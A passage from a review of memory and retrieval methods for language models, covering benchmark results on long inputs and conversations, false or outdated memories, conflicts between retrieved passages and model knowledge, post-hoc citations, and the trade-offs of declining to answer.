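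| Kind of task | Retrieval | Whole text | EM-LLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions (6 sets) | 41.6 | 43.8 | 41.3 |
| Summarising (3 sets) | 27.2 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| Following examples in the prompt (3 sets) | 39.4 | 34.1 | 69.1 |
| Finding the passage that fits a summary (1 set) | 65.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Completing code (2 sets) | 15.9 | 18.8 | 65.9 |
| All 15 sets | 36.4 | 39.3 | 51.6 |

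EM-LLM scores 12 points higher overall than giving the model the whole text, but nearly all of that lead comes from the code tasks and the tasks with examples in the prompt. In one of the latter, where the model sees labelled questions and has to label a new one, it scored 4.5% with the whole text and 71.5% with EM-LLM. Better memory probably doesn't explain this gap, because the whole text includes every example. Fountas and colleagues ran the whole-text version through an outside provider's interface and EM-LLM on their own machines, so a difference in prompt format may explain it. InfLLM, an earlier method that cuts the text into blocks of fixed size, averaged 51.1 with the same model. EM-LLM's division of the text at surprising tokens therefore added only about half a point over InfLLM.

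Results on longer inputs are mixed. On multiple-choice questions about novels, EM-LLM scored 44.5%, compared with 58.1% for a model given the whole text and 64.2% for ordinary retrieval. When asked to look up a value in a very long list, EM-LLM scored 96.8%, compared with 92.6% for a model given the whole text and 31.8% for retrieval. EM-LLM also found a passkey hidden in more than five million tokens, far beyond the model's context window. It seems good at finding an exact string in a very long input, but it did no better than simpler methods on questions about a document. The developers ran all these tests themselves, on models with at most 8 billion parameters.

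### Invented facts in biographies

Kollias, Das and Chaudhury (2024), in *Generation Constraint Scaling Can Mitigate Hallucination*, tested whether Larimar's memory matrix could keep invented facts out of biographies. They took 238 biographies by GPT-3, which contained many false statements, and the Wikipedia entries for the same people. For each person, they stored pairs of sentences in the memory, each made up of a sentence from GPT-3's text and the true sentence that should follow it. They then gave Larimar only GPT-3's sentence and had it use the memory to write the next one.

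Larimar scored 0.39 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much two texts share the same words in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. GRACE, a rival method that stores corrections inside one of a model's layers, scored 0.49.

Kollias and colleagues then compared the vector that Larimar wrote to its memory with the vector it read back. The two pointed in almost the same direction, but the second was three to four times shorter. The researchers multiplied the second vector by a fixed number s before passing it to the part of the model that generates text.

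| s | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Scaling by 4 nearly doubled the score and required no training. The model scored 0.79 when given the stored vector itself, which scaling can at best reproduce.

This tests recall more than hallucination, because the memory already contained the right sentence. ROUGE-L also measures shared words, whether or not the claims are true. One subject was John Russell Reynolds, a neurologist whom GPT-3 had described as a lawyer. With scaling, Larimar correctly wrote that he was born in Romsey and took a medical degree, but it also wrote that he was educated in "Parliament" and became a Queen's Counsel.

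Larimar had 1.3 billion parameters in this experiment and GRACE used a model with 1.5 billion, both very small by current standards. *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?* (2025), which builds on Larimar, found that Larimar's basic mechanisms were not enough to connect several facts. The experiment with Larimar and GRACE is good evidence that a stored fact can have too little influence on what a model writes. It is unknown whether the same adjustment would reduce false claims in a large model.

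### Long conversations

Most tests of conversational memory use LoCoMo or LongMemEval. The public version of LoCoMo has ten conversations, each between two invented people. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) gives their average length as 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, in up to 32 sessions. Language models wrote the dialogues from character descriptions and timelines of events, and people checked them for consistency. Some questions require finding one fact, while others require combining facts, working out when something happened or adding general knowledge. A fifth group, called adversarial, is about things the conversation does not contain.

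LoCoMo has 1,986 questions, but *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) and many other papers leave out the adversarial ones and use only 1,540. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) explains that most of the systems it compares do not support adversarial questions. This is a serious omission for research on hallucination, since these questions test whether a system invents an answer when it has no evidence.

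*LongMemEval* (2024) tests five abilities: finding a stated fact, combining sessions, reasoning about time, using the latest version of a fact that has changed, and declining to answer. The usual version has 500 questions, each with its own user-assistant chat history of about 115,000 tokens.

On LoCoMo, supplying the whole conversation is hard to beat. When Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0, GPT-4o-mini answered 72.9% of the questions correctly with the whole conversation in its prompt, compared with 68.4% using the graph version of Mem0 and 66.9% using the plain version. A 16,000-token conversation fits easily in a modern context window, so a memory system's main advantage here is a shorter prompt.

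Memory did better on the longer histories of LongMemEval. GPT-4o-mini scored 63.8% with Zep, a system that stores memories with their dates in a graph, and 55.4% with the whole history in its context, Zep's developers reported. The gap may be smaller for newer models that lose less accuracy on long inputs.

Mem0 and Zep both sell memory products, and in 2025 they argued publicly about their scores on the LoCoMo benchmark. In its paper, Mem0 reported a score of 66% for Zep, just below its own. Zep replied that Mem0 had set up Zep's software wrongly, for example in how it recorded the times of messages, and published a score of 84%, which it later corrected to 75%. Mem0 recalculated the result as 58% and objected that Zep had counted the adversarial questions inconsistently. Zep's published scores thus ranged from 58% to 84%, a larger difference than most of the improvements that memory papers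 report. *MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reprints a later comparison by the developers of a third system, MemOS, who also ranked their own system first, with 75.8% against 64.6% for Mem0 and 59.2% for Zep.

Scores have risen since then. *HERO* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems on LoCoMo, using Qwen2.5-72B to write the answers. Its own system, which retrieves the original dialogue, scored 88.0%. EverMemOS, which uses a language model to rewrite the dialogue into compact memories, scored 84.0%, and Mem0 scored 64.7%. Keeping the original words may help, but it cannot fully explain the result, because a simpler system that links passages in a graph scored only 60.3%. *HERO* did not test giving Qwen the whole conversation in this comparison, although it would have fitted in the model's context window. For LongMemEval, *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports published scores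 of 68% to 85% for memory systems, depending on the model and the version of the test.

Unlike most developers, Rusu and colleagues published a result unfavorable to their own design. On LongMemEval, a plain search of the original messages led to correct answers on 53.6% of questions, compared with 45.4% for their graph memory. The graph did better only on questions about time, with 29.3% correct against 27.8% for plain search. On questions about facts that had changed, it did worse, with 51.3% against 59.0%, although tracking changes is one of the main reasons to build such a memory.

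Memory helps most clearly when a conversation no longer fits in the context window. Milosevic simulated research projects of up to 15,000 messages and put 1,440 questions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Given the full history, the models failed at 10,000 messages because the text exceeded the limit of about 120,000 tokens. Given a running profile of the project and the last ten messages, they answered 70% to 85% correctly. The failure does not show how accurately a model with a larger window would read the same history.

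In Milosevic's comparison, ordinary retrieval answered 80% to 85% of questions about early facts, such as the original hypothesis, but none about the current state of the project, such as the latest significance threshold. The profile did better on numbers and dates, so Milosevic suggests sending different kinds of questions to different systems.

Every memory system tested so far seems to lose some accuracy as the input gets longer. In *Locomo-Plus* (2026), recall of simple, localised facts stayed reliable as dialogues grew longer, but recall of information spread over several points in time got steadily worse.

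### Keeping, pruning and polluting an agent's experience

An agent can also use memory to learn from earlier attempts at similar tasks. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) tested this with GPT-5 mini in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent reads descriptions and types commands to find and move objects. After each task, software stored a summary of what the agent had done and whether it had succeeded. During later tasks, the software retrieved the five summaries that best matched the current one.

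Reddy compared four ways of managing this store: keeping nothing, keeping everything, keeping the newest 50 summaries, and keeping the 50 with the highest scores. The score favoured successful attempts, penalised those that duplicated others, and took several other features into account.

Reddy polluted the memory by adding three failed attempts at the same task after every real entry, so three-quarters of the entries were junk. In the last column, the agent worked on 50 new tasks and could use its memories of 100 earlier tasks but could not add new memories.

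| What the agent keeps | Ordinary memory, successes in 100 | Polluted memory, successes in 100 | New tasks, successes in 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 86 | 88 | 39 |
| Everything | 97.5 | 95 | 47 |
| Newest 50 | 96 | 94 | 48 |
| Highest-scoring 50 | 96 | 97 | 49 |

The first column averages two runs, and the others come from one run each. Memory clearly helped, and it also reduced the average number of steps on the new tasks from 21 without memory to 9.5 with the highest-scoring entries. The differences between the three kinds of memory are small enough to be due to chance. With ordinary memory, an agent could discard half of its experience without a measurable loss.

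Pollution hurt the search much more than it hurt the agent's success. When the agent kept every entry, the share of useful entries among the five retrieved fell from 20.2% to 12.4%. When it kept only the 50 newest, the share fell from 15.8% to 3.8%. When it kept only the 50 highest-scoring, the share barely changed, from 16.9% to 16.6%. Searching by similarity alone did not separate the failed attempts from the successful ones.

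Yet the agent completed 94 of 100 tasks even with almost no useful entries, although self-conditioning might have led to a worse result because the prompt was full of failures. GPT-5 mini is a strong model for these tasks, and the simulation reports at once when a command does not work, so the agent could probably recover from bad advice. The junk was also easy to identify by its score because it carried a record of failure. A false memory with a record of success would be harder to remove. Reddy points out that this test favours the scoring method and that ordinary use of ALFWorld produced no such pollution.

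In conversations, a growing store can do more harm. Rusu and colleagues first built a separate graph for each LongMemEval question from that question's history alone, and answered 45.4% of the questions correctly. When they put the histories for all 500 questions into one graph, accuracy fell to 30.0%. This is an extreme case because the histories were not written as one person's life and may contradict each other, but it shows how much irrelevant memories can interfere with a search.

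Pruning the large graph did not restore accuracy. One round of the forgetting method removed 9.8% of the graph's entries, and accuracy went from 30.0% to 28.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The method saved some space, but the entries it removed were evidently not the ones causing the errors.

### How memory systems create errors

A memory system can lead to a wrong answer because it stored something false, failed to replace an old fact, or retrieved the right memory but the model didn't use it. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) measured errors separately at three stages: extracting memories from a conversation, updating them, and answering questions.

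Language models invented 20 users with jobs, friends and changing tastes, and wrote about 1,500 turns of conversation for each. The conversations came with 3,467 questions and a list of 14,948 things that a system should or should not remember. The conversations also contained 2,648 traps, in which the assistant mentions a false memory and the user does not confirm it. Human annotators checked more than half of the sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

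Their examples show what can go wrong at each stage.

| Stage | What the user said | What the system recorded or answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction | A new interest in parrots had changed an earlier dislike of them. | The user dislikes parrots. |
| Extraction | Linda and Joseph had been supportive, after the assistant had named Linda and Mark. | Mark was supportive. |
| Updating | The user's health had worsened to "poor". | The user's health improved to "good". |
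| Answering | The user was now a senior researcher. | The user is a lead research scientist. |

Each system processed the conversations in order. GPT-4o answered each question using the 20 most relevant memories, and also judged the results. The table gives the rates for the version with about 160,000 tokens per user. Zep's software does not list the memories from a given session, so Chen, Niu and colleagues could not score its extraction.

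| System | Required memories stored | Accuracy of stored memories | Updates correct | Updates missed | Answers correct | Answers hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% | 30.0% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% | 15.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% | 22.2% |
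| Zep | – | – | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% |

The accuracy figures do not mean that systems invented 40% of what they stored, because extraction is supposed to leave out irrelevant material as well as false material. Mem0's memories that matched an item on the reference list received 86% of the available credit on average. The published counts imply that its other memories received only about 14%, but some of these may be true but trivial.

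Systems replaced an old fact with a wrong new one in at most 1.2% of the required updates. Much more often, they did not make the update at all. If the original fact is still in the store, it is now out of date, but the model has no indication of this. In many other cases, the original fact was missing too, so there was nothing to update.

Storing more memories also meant storing more false ones. MemOS recorded the most required facts but ignored only 44.9% of the traps. In a second version, Chen, Niu and colleagues padded each history to a million tokens with unrelated questions and answers. MemOS then ignored 28.9% of the traps. Mem0 ignored 87.7%, mainly because it stored so little. It recorded only 3.2% of the required facts, and the model could not answer 54.6% of the questions.

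HaluMem uses invented dialogues, and several of its authors also developed MemOS, the best system in the table. It can show where memory systems make errors, but not how many errors they prevent, because it compares them only with one another.

### Mixing kinds of memory

Ha and colleagues argue that many false memories arise because systems store different kinds of information together. In their main example, a wrong answer can be traced to a conversation in which a user with asthma mentions that ibuprofen can trigger asthma symptoms, and also that a friend took it for a headache and felt better.

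1. The system turns the friend's experience into a general statement, "Ibuprofen is effective for headaches", and does not record the warning about asthma.
2. The store also contains a rule for the assistant, which is to recommend common painkillers for headaches.
3. Weeks later, the user has a headache and asks whether to take ibuprofen.
4. The search returns the general statement, the friend's experience and the rule, because all of them are about headaches.
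5. The model recommends ibuprofen.

The false memory is the general statement in step 1. Even if the system had also stored the warning, the search might have ranked it too low to be included in the prompt.

To find out how common such errors are, Ha and colleagues examined 300 wrong answers from existing systems on LoCoMo. They classified the errors with help from GPT-5.2, and people agreed with 93% of its detailed labels in a check. When a system answered a question that the conversation could not answer, 97.7% of the errors began in writing to memory. When the conversation did contain the answer, 63.8% of the errors began in retrieval. Interference between different kinds of memory played a part in 66.6% of the errors on unanswerable questions and 55.6% of those on answerable ones.

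MemGuard keeps lasting facts, particular events and rules of behaviour in three separate stores. A language model splits each conversation into single statements, assigns each a type, and rereads the conversation for anything it missed. MemGuard compares new statements only with others of the same type, so a statement about a friend's headache cannot overwrite a medical fact. Links between the stores connect related statements.

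For each question, the model estimates how useful facts, events and rules will be and divides the search accordingly. If the search is for 20 entries and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the software retrieves 12 facts, 6 events and 2 rules. It then follows links from these results to related statements and keeps the 20 best entries.

On HaluMem, MemGuard's stored memories were 89.5% accurate, compared with 61.9% for the best earlier system. MemGuard also made 71.5% of the required updates correctly, compared with 62.1% for MemOS. But Ha and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to run MemGuard and GPT-4.1 to judge it, while the older results used GPT-4o for both. When they switched to GPT-4o on a fifth of the data, accuracy was 74.5%, so the gain from MemGuard's design is probably closer to 13 points than to 28.

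Separate stores are not enough by themselves. On another set of questions about personal memories, splitting a shared store into three lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 69.7%, because related evidence ended up in different stores. Dividing the search by type raised accuracy to 74.2%, and following the links raised it to 79.4%. MemGuard is also slow to store memories, taking about 18 seconds to add ten, compared with a fifth of a second for MemOS.

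The strongest evidence that MemGuard reduces hallucination comes from LoCoMo's adversarial questions, which Ha and colleagues kept. With GPT-4o-mini, MemGuard handled 89.5% of them correctly, compared with 68.8% for a competing system, A-Mem. Retrieving more memories improved MemGuard's results on answerable questions but worsened them on adversarial ones, probably because loosely related memories made the model more likely to answer.

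On LoCoMo's 1,540 answerable questions, MemGuard's published figures work out to about 71.5%, against 75.8% for MemOS. MemGuard's overall LoCoMo score is higher, at 75.5%, because it includes the adversarial questions, which the MemOS score leaves out. MemGuard also trailed on LongMemEval, with 60.0% against 77.8% for MemOS.

Cleaner memories have not yet led to better final answers on HaluMem either. With MemGuard, the model answered 59.5% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 16.3%, slightly worse than MemOS on both counts. The best model in *MemReader* (2026) stored 96.6% of the required memories and made 94.6% of the updates correctly, but MemOS still had the most correct answers and the fewest hallucinated ones. Poor retrieval can explain only part of this, because Ha and colleagues found in a separate check that MemGuard's search was about 90% accurate at retrieving the memories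 the questions required.

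## Why models depart from the evidence they retrieve

A model can answer incorrectly even after a good search, as the results with MemGuard showed. The retrieved text may cover only part of the question, or it may contradict what the model learned in training. The model can also base a claim on its training and attach a citation afterwards, or invent details about parts of a source it has not read.

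### Answering from incomplete evidence

A passage can be about the right subject without answering the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about the laboratory whose room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what the error means is relevant but does not name the laboratory.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines evidence as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is false, and as insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, a brochure that misprints the opening year of the Forth Bridge as 1980 is sufficient evidence for a question about when the bridge opened. The definition has to allow false answers because software that checks the evidence before the model answers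 does not have access to the correct answer.

Human annotators labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages, without using the reference answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels, so Joren and colleagues used it to label larger benchmarks. The table shows how four models did on the 115 pairs.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
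| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

When the evidence was insufficient, these models declined to answer at least half of the questions but answered 15% to 40% wrongly. Only 52 pairs had insufficient evidence, so a single answer changes a rate by about two percentage points. On the larger benchmarks, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined, especially when a question required several facts.

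Joren and colleagues suggest that models become more confident when given any retrieved text. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without passages and 66.1% incorrectly with insufficient passages. But the second figure covers only questions whose passages were insufficient, and those questions may be harder, so the passages may not have caused the whole increase.

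A system that declined to answer whenever the evidence was insufficient would lose many correct answers. On the benchmarks, the strongest models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient evidence. One such question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The passages listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to supply the role from parametric knowledge.

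Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right. A simple statistical model used both to predict hallucinations, and the system declined to answer when the predicted risk was above a threshold. The share of given answers that were correct was 2% to 10% higher than when the system used the model's confidence alone. For Gemini on HotpotQA, the gain was just over five points when the system answered about 70% of the questions. At that rate, 30 of every 100 questions would go unanswered, and the user would get about four fewer wrong answers than with confidence alone. The label added nothing for Gemma on MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time.

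The system could also search again instead of declining. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, describe a Google product in which one agent identifies missing information, such as a patient's allergies, and another searches for it. In Google's own test on 824 questions, the system answered 90.1% correctly even when it had to choose among four document collections. Google did not report how many of the remaining responses were wrong answers and how many were refusals, so this is weak evidence about hallucination.

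Checking for sufficient evidence does not help when the passage is wrong. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three small models to decline to answer if they lacked evidence. The models reliably declined when the evidence was missing, but they answered 41.6% of the questions for which Setiawan had edited a passage to support a wrong answer. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the planted error.

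### Choosing between the passage and memory

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested what models do when a passage contradicts their parametric knowledge. It asked them nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, first without a passage and then with one. It also altered the answer in each passage, for example by multiplying a dose by a number between 0.1 and 10 or replacing a name with a similar or absurd one.

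The table covers the cases in which only the model or only the passage was right. The remaining responses matched neither.

| Model | Wrong passage: followed it | Wrong passage: kept own answer | Right passage: followed it | Right passage: kept own answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
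| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

All the models accepted wrong passages far more often than they rejected right ones. They were more likely to follow a passage if its answer was plausible and if they had been unsure of their own. For example, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg when it had no passage, while the correct dose was 30 mg. It changed its answer to 45 mg when a passage gave that dose, but went back to 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg.

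Wu and colleagues tried to correct this by comparing the model's confidence in its answers with and without the passage. They converted each answer's average token probability to a percentile and kept the answer with the higher percentile. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, and it followed wrong passages about two-thirds less often, but it also rejected correct passages four times as often. ClashEval contains far more wrong passages than a normal collection, so the correction would probably help less in ordinary use.

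Adding passages can also weaken the influence of a wrong one. When Wu and colleagues added four similar passages to the prompt, GPT-4o followed the wrong passage 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%. But Claude Opus also became less likely to follow a right passage that corrected its own answer, and its rate fell from 90.1% to 77.8%.

Recent models still have this problem. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They chose 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that every model usually answered correctly, then had a language model write a convincing document supporting a wrong answer to each. The models adopted the document's answer in most cases. They did so less often on FaithEval, an older test whose false claims are more obvious.

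Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, so a user who saw only the explanation could miss the warning. Models that mentioned the conflict in their explanation were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Luo and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which forced the models to choose one answer. A longer answer can include both the document's claim and a warning that the claim may be wrong.

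Differences in the evidence help to explain why earlier studies disagreed about how often models follow a passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of these studies. In one from 2021, models kept their own answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in the passage. In a later one, models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. The kind of fact also matters, as *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages influenced models less on facts that change over time or are disputed. This is unfortunate, because a recent document is most useful for facts that change.

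### How the model loses the passage's information

A model can also contradict a passage that is correct and relevant. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause inside Llama models, which process text in layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network adds information learned in training. Both add their output to a running vector, which the model uses after the last layer to compute the probability of the next token.

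Sun and colleagues measured each part's contribution separately. For an attention head, they took the 10% of passage tokens that received the most attention and compared their average vector with the vector of the token being written. A high cosine similarity gives a high context score, E. For a feed-forward network, they measured how much it changed the probabilities of possible next words, which gives a knowledge score, P. Their detector combines the scores as

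hallucination score = α × P − β × E,

where each score is a sum over selected parts of the model, and α and β are positive weights fitted to examples.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had lower context scores in hallucinated responses than in truthful ones, while the feed-forward networks in the later layers had higher knowledge scores. The heads most closely linked to hallucination were often copying heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. These heads sometimes attended to the wrong text, but more often they attended to the right text and the model lost the information afterward. Similarly, in the long-input experiments, a model could recite the evidence but failed to use it.

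Sun and colleagues tested whether these parts affect the output by adding noise to the copying heads' attention and amplifying the late feed-forward networks. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful responses more than the same changes elsewhere in the model. To reduce hallucinations, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the late feed-forward networks whenever the hallucination score was high. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

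The detector works moderately well. On RAGTruth, a human-labelled dataset, it scored a hallucinated response higher than a truthful one about 75% of the time for two Llama models and 82% for a third, where guessing would give 50%. But *TPA* (2025) finds that the contrast between memory and context is not enough for reliable detection. One internal signal indicated hallucination in Llama-2-7B but accuracy in the 13-billion-parameter version. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) adds that the space needed for the detector's attention data grows with the square of the input length. Like EM-LLM, the detector requires access to the model's internals.

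### Adding the citation after the claim

A citation may support a claim even though the model did not use the source to write it. For example, a model may use what it learned in training to write that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a retrieved passage that supports this. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They describe such a citation as correct but not faithful, because a faithful citation must both support the claim and have influenced what the model wrote.

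Their experiment used Command R+, a model built for answering with citations.

1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens, and added it to the end of another passage.
3. The model answered again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

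A passage does not support a claim about the largest penguin just because the words "Emperor penguin" have been added to the end. Command R+ still cited passages altered this way in 12% of cases when they came from random documents, 57% when they were relevant but the model had not cited them before, and 55% when the model had cited them for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. When the words were planted in a relevant passage that the model had not previously cited, the model moved its citation to that passage in 2.9% to 14.8% of cases, depending on the dataset. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into a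 summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead.

The control also showed that counting a citation anywhere in the answer is misleading for passages the model had already cited for something else. The researchers had chosen these passages because the model cited them, so without the planted words it cited them every time. With the planted words, it cited them in 79% to 90% of cases, which doesn't show that the words led to the citations. This makes the 55% figure for Command R+ hard to interpret without a similar control.

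Training a model to give correct answers does not seem to solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1 and two other search agents trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct final answers. None had a clearly lower rate than the original. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured more directly how often claims came from the model's memory. They chose a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They then replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number, that number must have come from memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims across six small models, and the rate rose when the false date was further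 from the true one. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these remembered claims still carried a citation.

A model may state a claim from memory and then cite a passage for it. If the passage supports the claim, the claim is not a hallucination, and a reader can still check it. But the model may cite a passage that only shares a few words with the claim. Even when the source agrees with the answer, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may have searched for a source that agreed.

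### Filling in what the model has not read

Search results often give an agent only a short extract or an abstract. Suppose an agent reads only the abstract of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* and writes: "Wallat et al. tested leading chatbots on medical and legal questions and found that 57% of their citations were unfaithful." The paper exists, but most of this plausible-sounding claim is wrong.

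| Atomic claim | In the abstract | In the full paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The paper studies whether citations are faithful. | Yes | Yes |
| It tested leading chatbots. | The abstract names no model. | It tested one model, Command R+. |
| The questions were medical and legal. | The abstract does not describe them. | They were ordinary Google queries. |
| 57% of the citations were unfaithful. | "up to 57% of the citations" | 57% was the rate for one of three kinds of altered passage. |

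The agent added the chatbots and the subjects. Reports of experiments usually state what the researchers tested, so a model writing one tends to fill in typical details when the extract gives none. The last error comes from the abstract, which makes the result sound broader than it was. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the same figure of up to 57% for "current attributed RAG systems", a far larger group than the single model in the experiment.

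Many models showed the same habit in *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) when the evidence was incomplete, filling gaps with statements that fitted the passages but had no support in them. The habit may also explain some of the content-grounding failures that Fan and colleagues saw with web search, though the failure rate alone is not enough to tell how many came from unread text. The habit is hard to remove because it often helps, as it did with the question about *Claudine's Return*.

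### What the remedies gain and cost

One remedy is to make the model copy the words that support each claim, so that software can check whether they appear in the source. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, none of the 35 numbers that Qwen2.5-7B remembered appeared in the passage it cited, while 96.5% of the numbers it took from the passages did. Searching the cited passage for each number would have caught all 35 errors and wrongly flagged about 13 of the 373 other cited claims.

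However, a passage can share a phrase with the model's answer without supporting it. The altered Batman summary contained four words from the answer but was about something else. A quotation therefore needs to include the subject and any conditions, and a person or model still has to judge whether it supports the claim. None of these experiments required models to quote, so the effect on unanswered questions is unknown. Requiring quotations would probably also remove some correct claims that combine several passages or draw on parametric knowledge.

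A checking pass can make that judgement, but its quality varies greatly. Abbas and colleagues tested a small model trained to decide whether one text supports another, and it separated remembered claims from the rest no better than chance. They argue that this is unavoidable because a model chooses citations that agree with its answer. But in their experiment the cited passages gave a different number from the answer, so a good checker should have detected the mismatch. The result is better evidence that small checkers miss changed numbers than that checking cannot work.

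The checker also needs the full text, as the comparison between SAFE and a full-text checker suggested. In the example above, a check against the abstract alone would have found no support for the chatbots or the subjects, but it would have passed the 57% figure.

Flagging a claim leaves it in the answer, so the cost is the reader's time instead of an unanswered question. If missing an error is c times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile when

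precision > 1 / (1 + c),

where precision is the share of flags that are right. Abbas and colleagues' best detector of remembered claims reached at most 45%, which is too low if the two mistakes are equally bad. If a missed error is five times as bad, the required precision falls to about 17%. Under that assumption, flagging cut the total cost by as much as 46% for one model, but it meant flagging 35% of the claims.

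Developers can also train a model to abstain. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions. In one version, they substituted "I don't know" for the answers to 400 questions that had insufficient evidence. The table shows the results on MuSiQue, all with retrieved passages.

| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Ordinary answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
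| One-fifth "I don't know" | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

The training made the model decline less often and give more wrong answers. Ordinary training had removed its tendency to decline, and the extra examples restored only a little of it. The model was small and the training was unstable, so the result does not show that such training always fails. Rewards that penalise wrong answers, like the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks, might work better.

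Declining more questions doesn't necessarily prevent many errors. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared three commercial systems, and its rates give the following results per 1,000 questions.

| System | Declined | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 33 | 948 | 19 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 111 | 867 | 22 |
| Gemini | 2 | 968 | 30 |

OpenAI's system made 11 fewer errors than Gemini's but also gave 20 fewer correct answers. CustomGPT.ai declined to answer over three times as many questions as OpenAI's system without making fewer errors. These are different products, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of declining to answer, but it shows why developers should report refusals alongside accuracy.

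In a long report, a model can leave out an unsupported detail and still answer the rest. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions that the evidence covers only in part, where a model should answer some parts and decline others. An agent that had read only the abstract about citations could report what the paper studied and say that it did not know which models the researchers had tested, so the reader would miss one detail instead of the whole answer.

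## How often answers given with search remain unsupported

Models that search before they answer still make many claims that their sources do not support. In recent tests, the share of unsupported claims ranges from about one in nine in Google's search summaries to about one in three on questions that researchers designed to be hard. The rates differ mainly because the tests use different questions and different rules for counting.

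### A test with hard questions and strict rules

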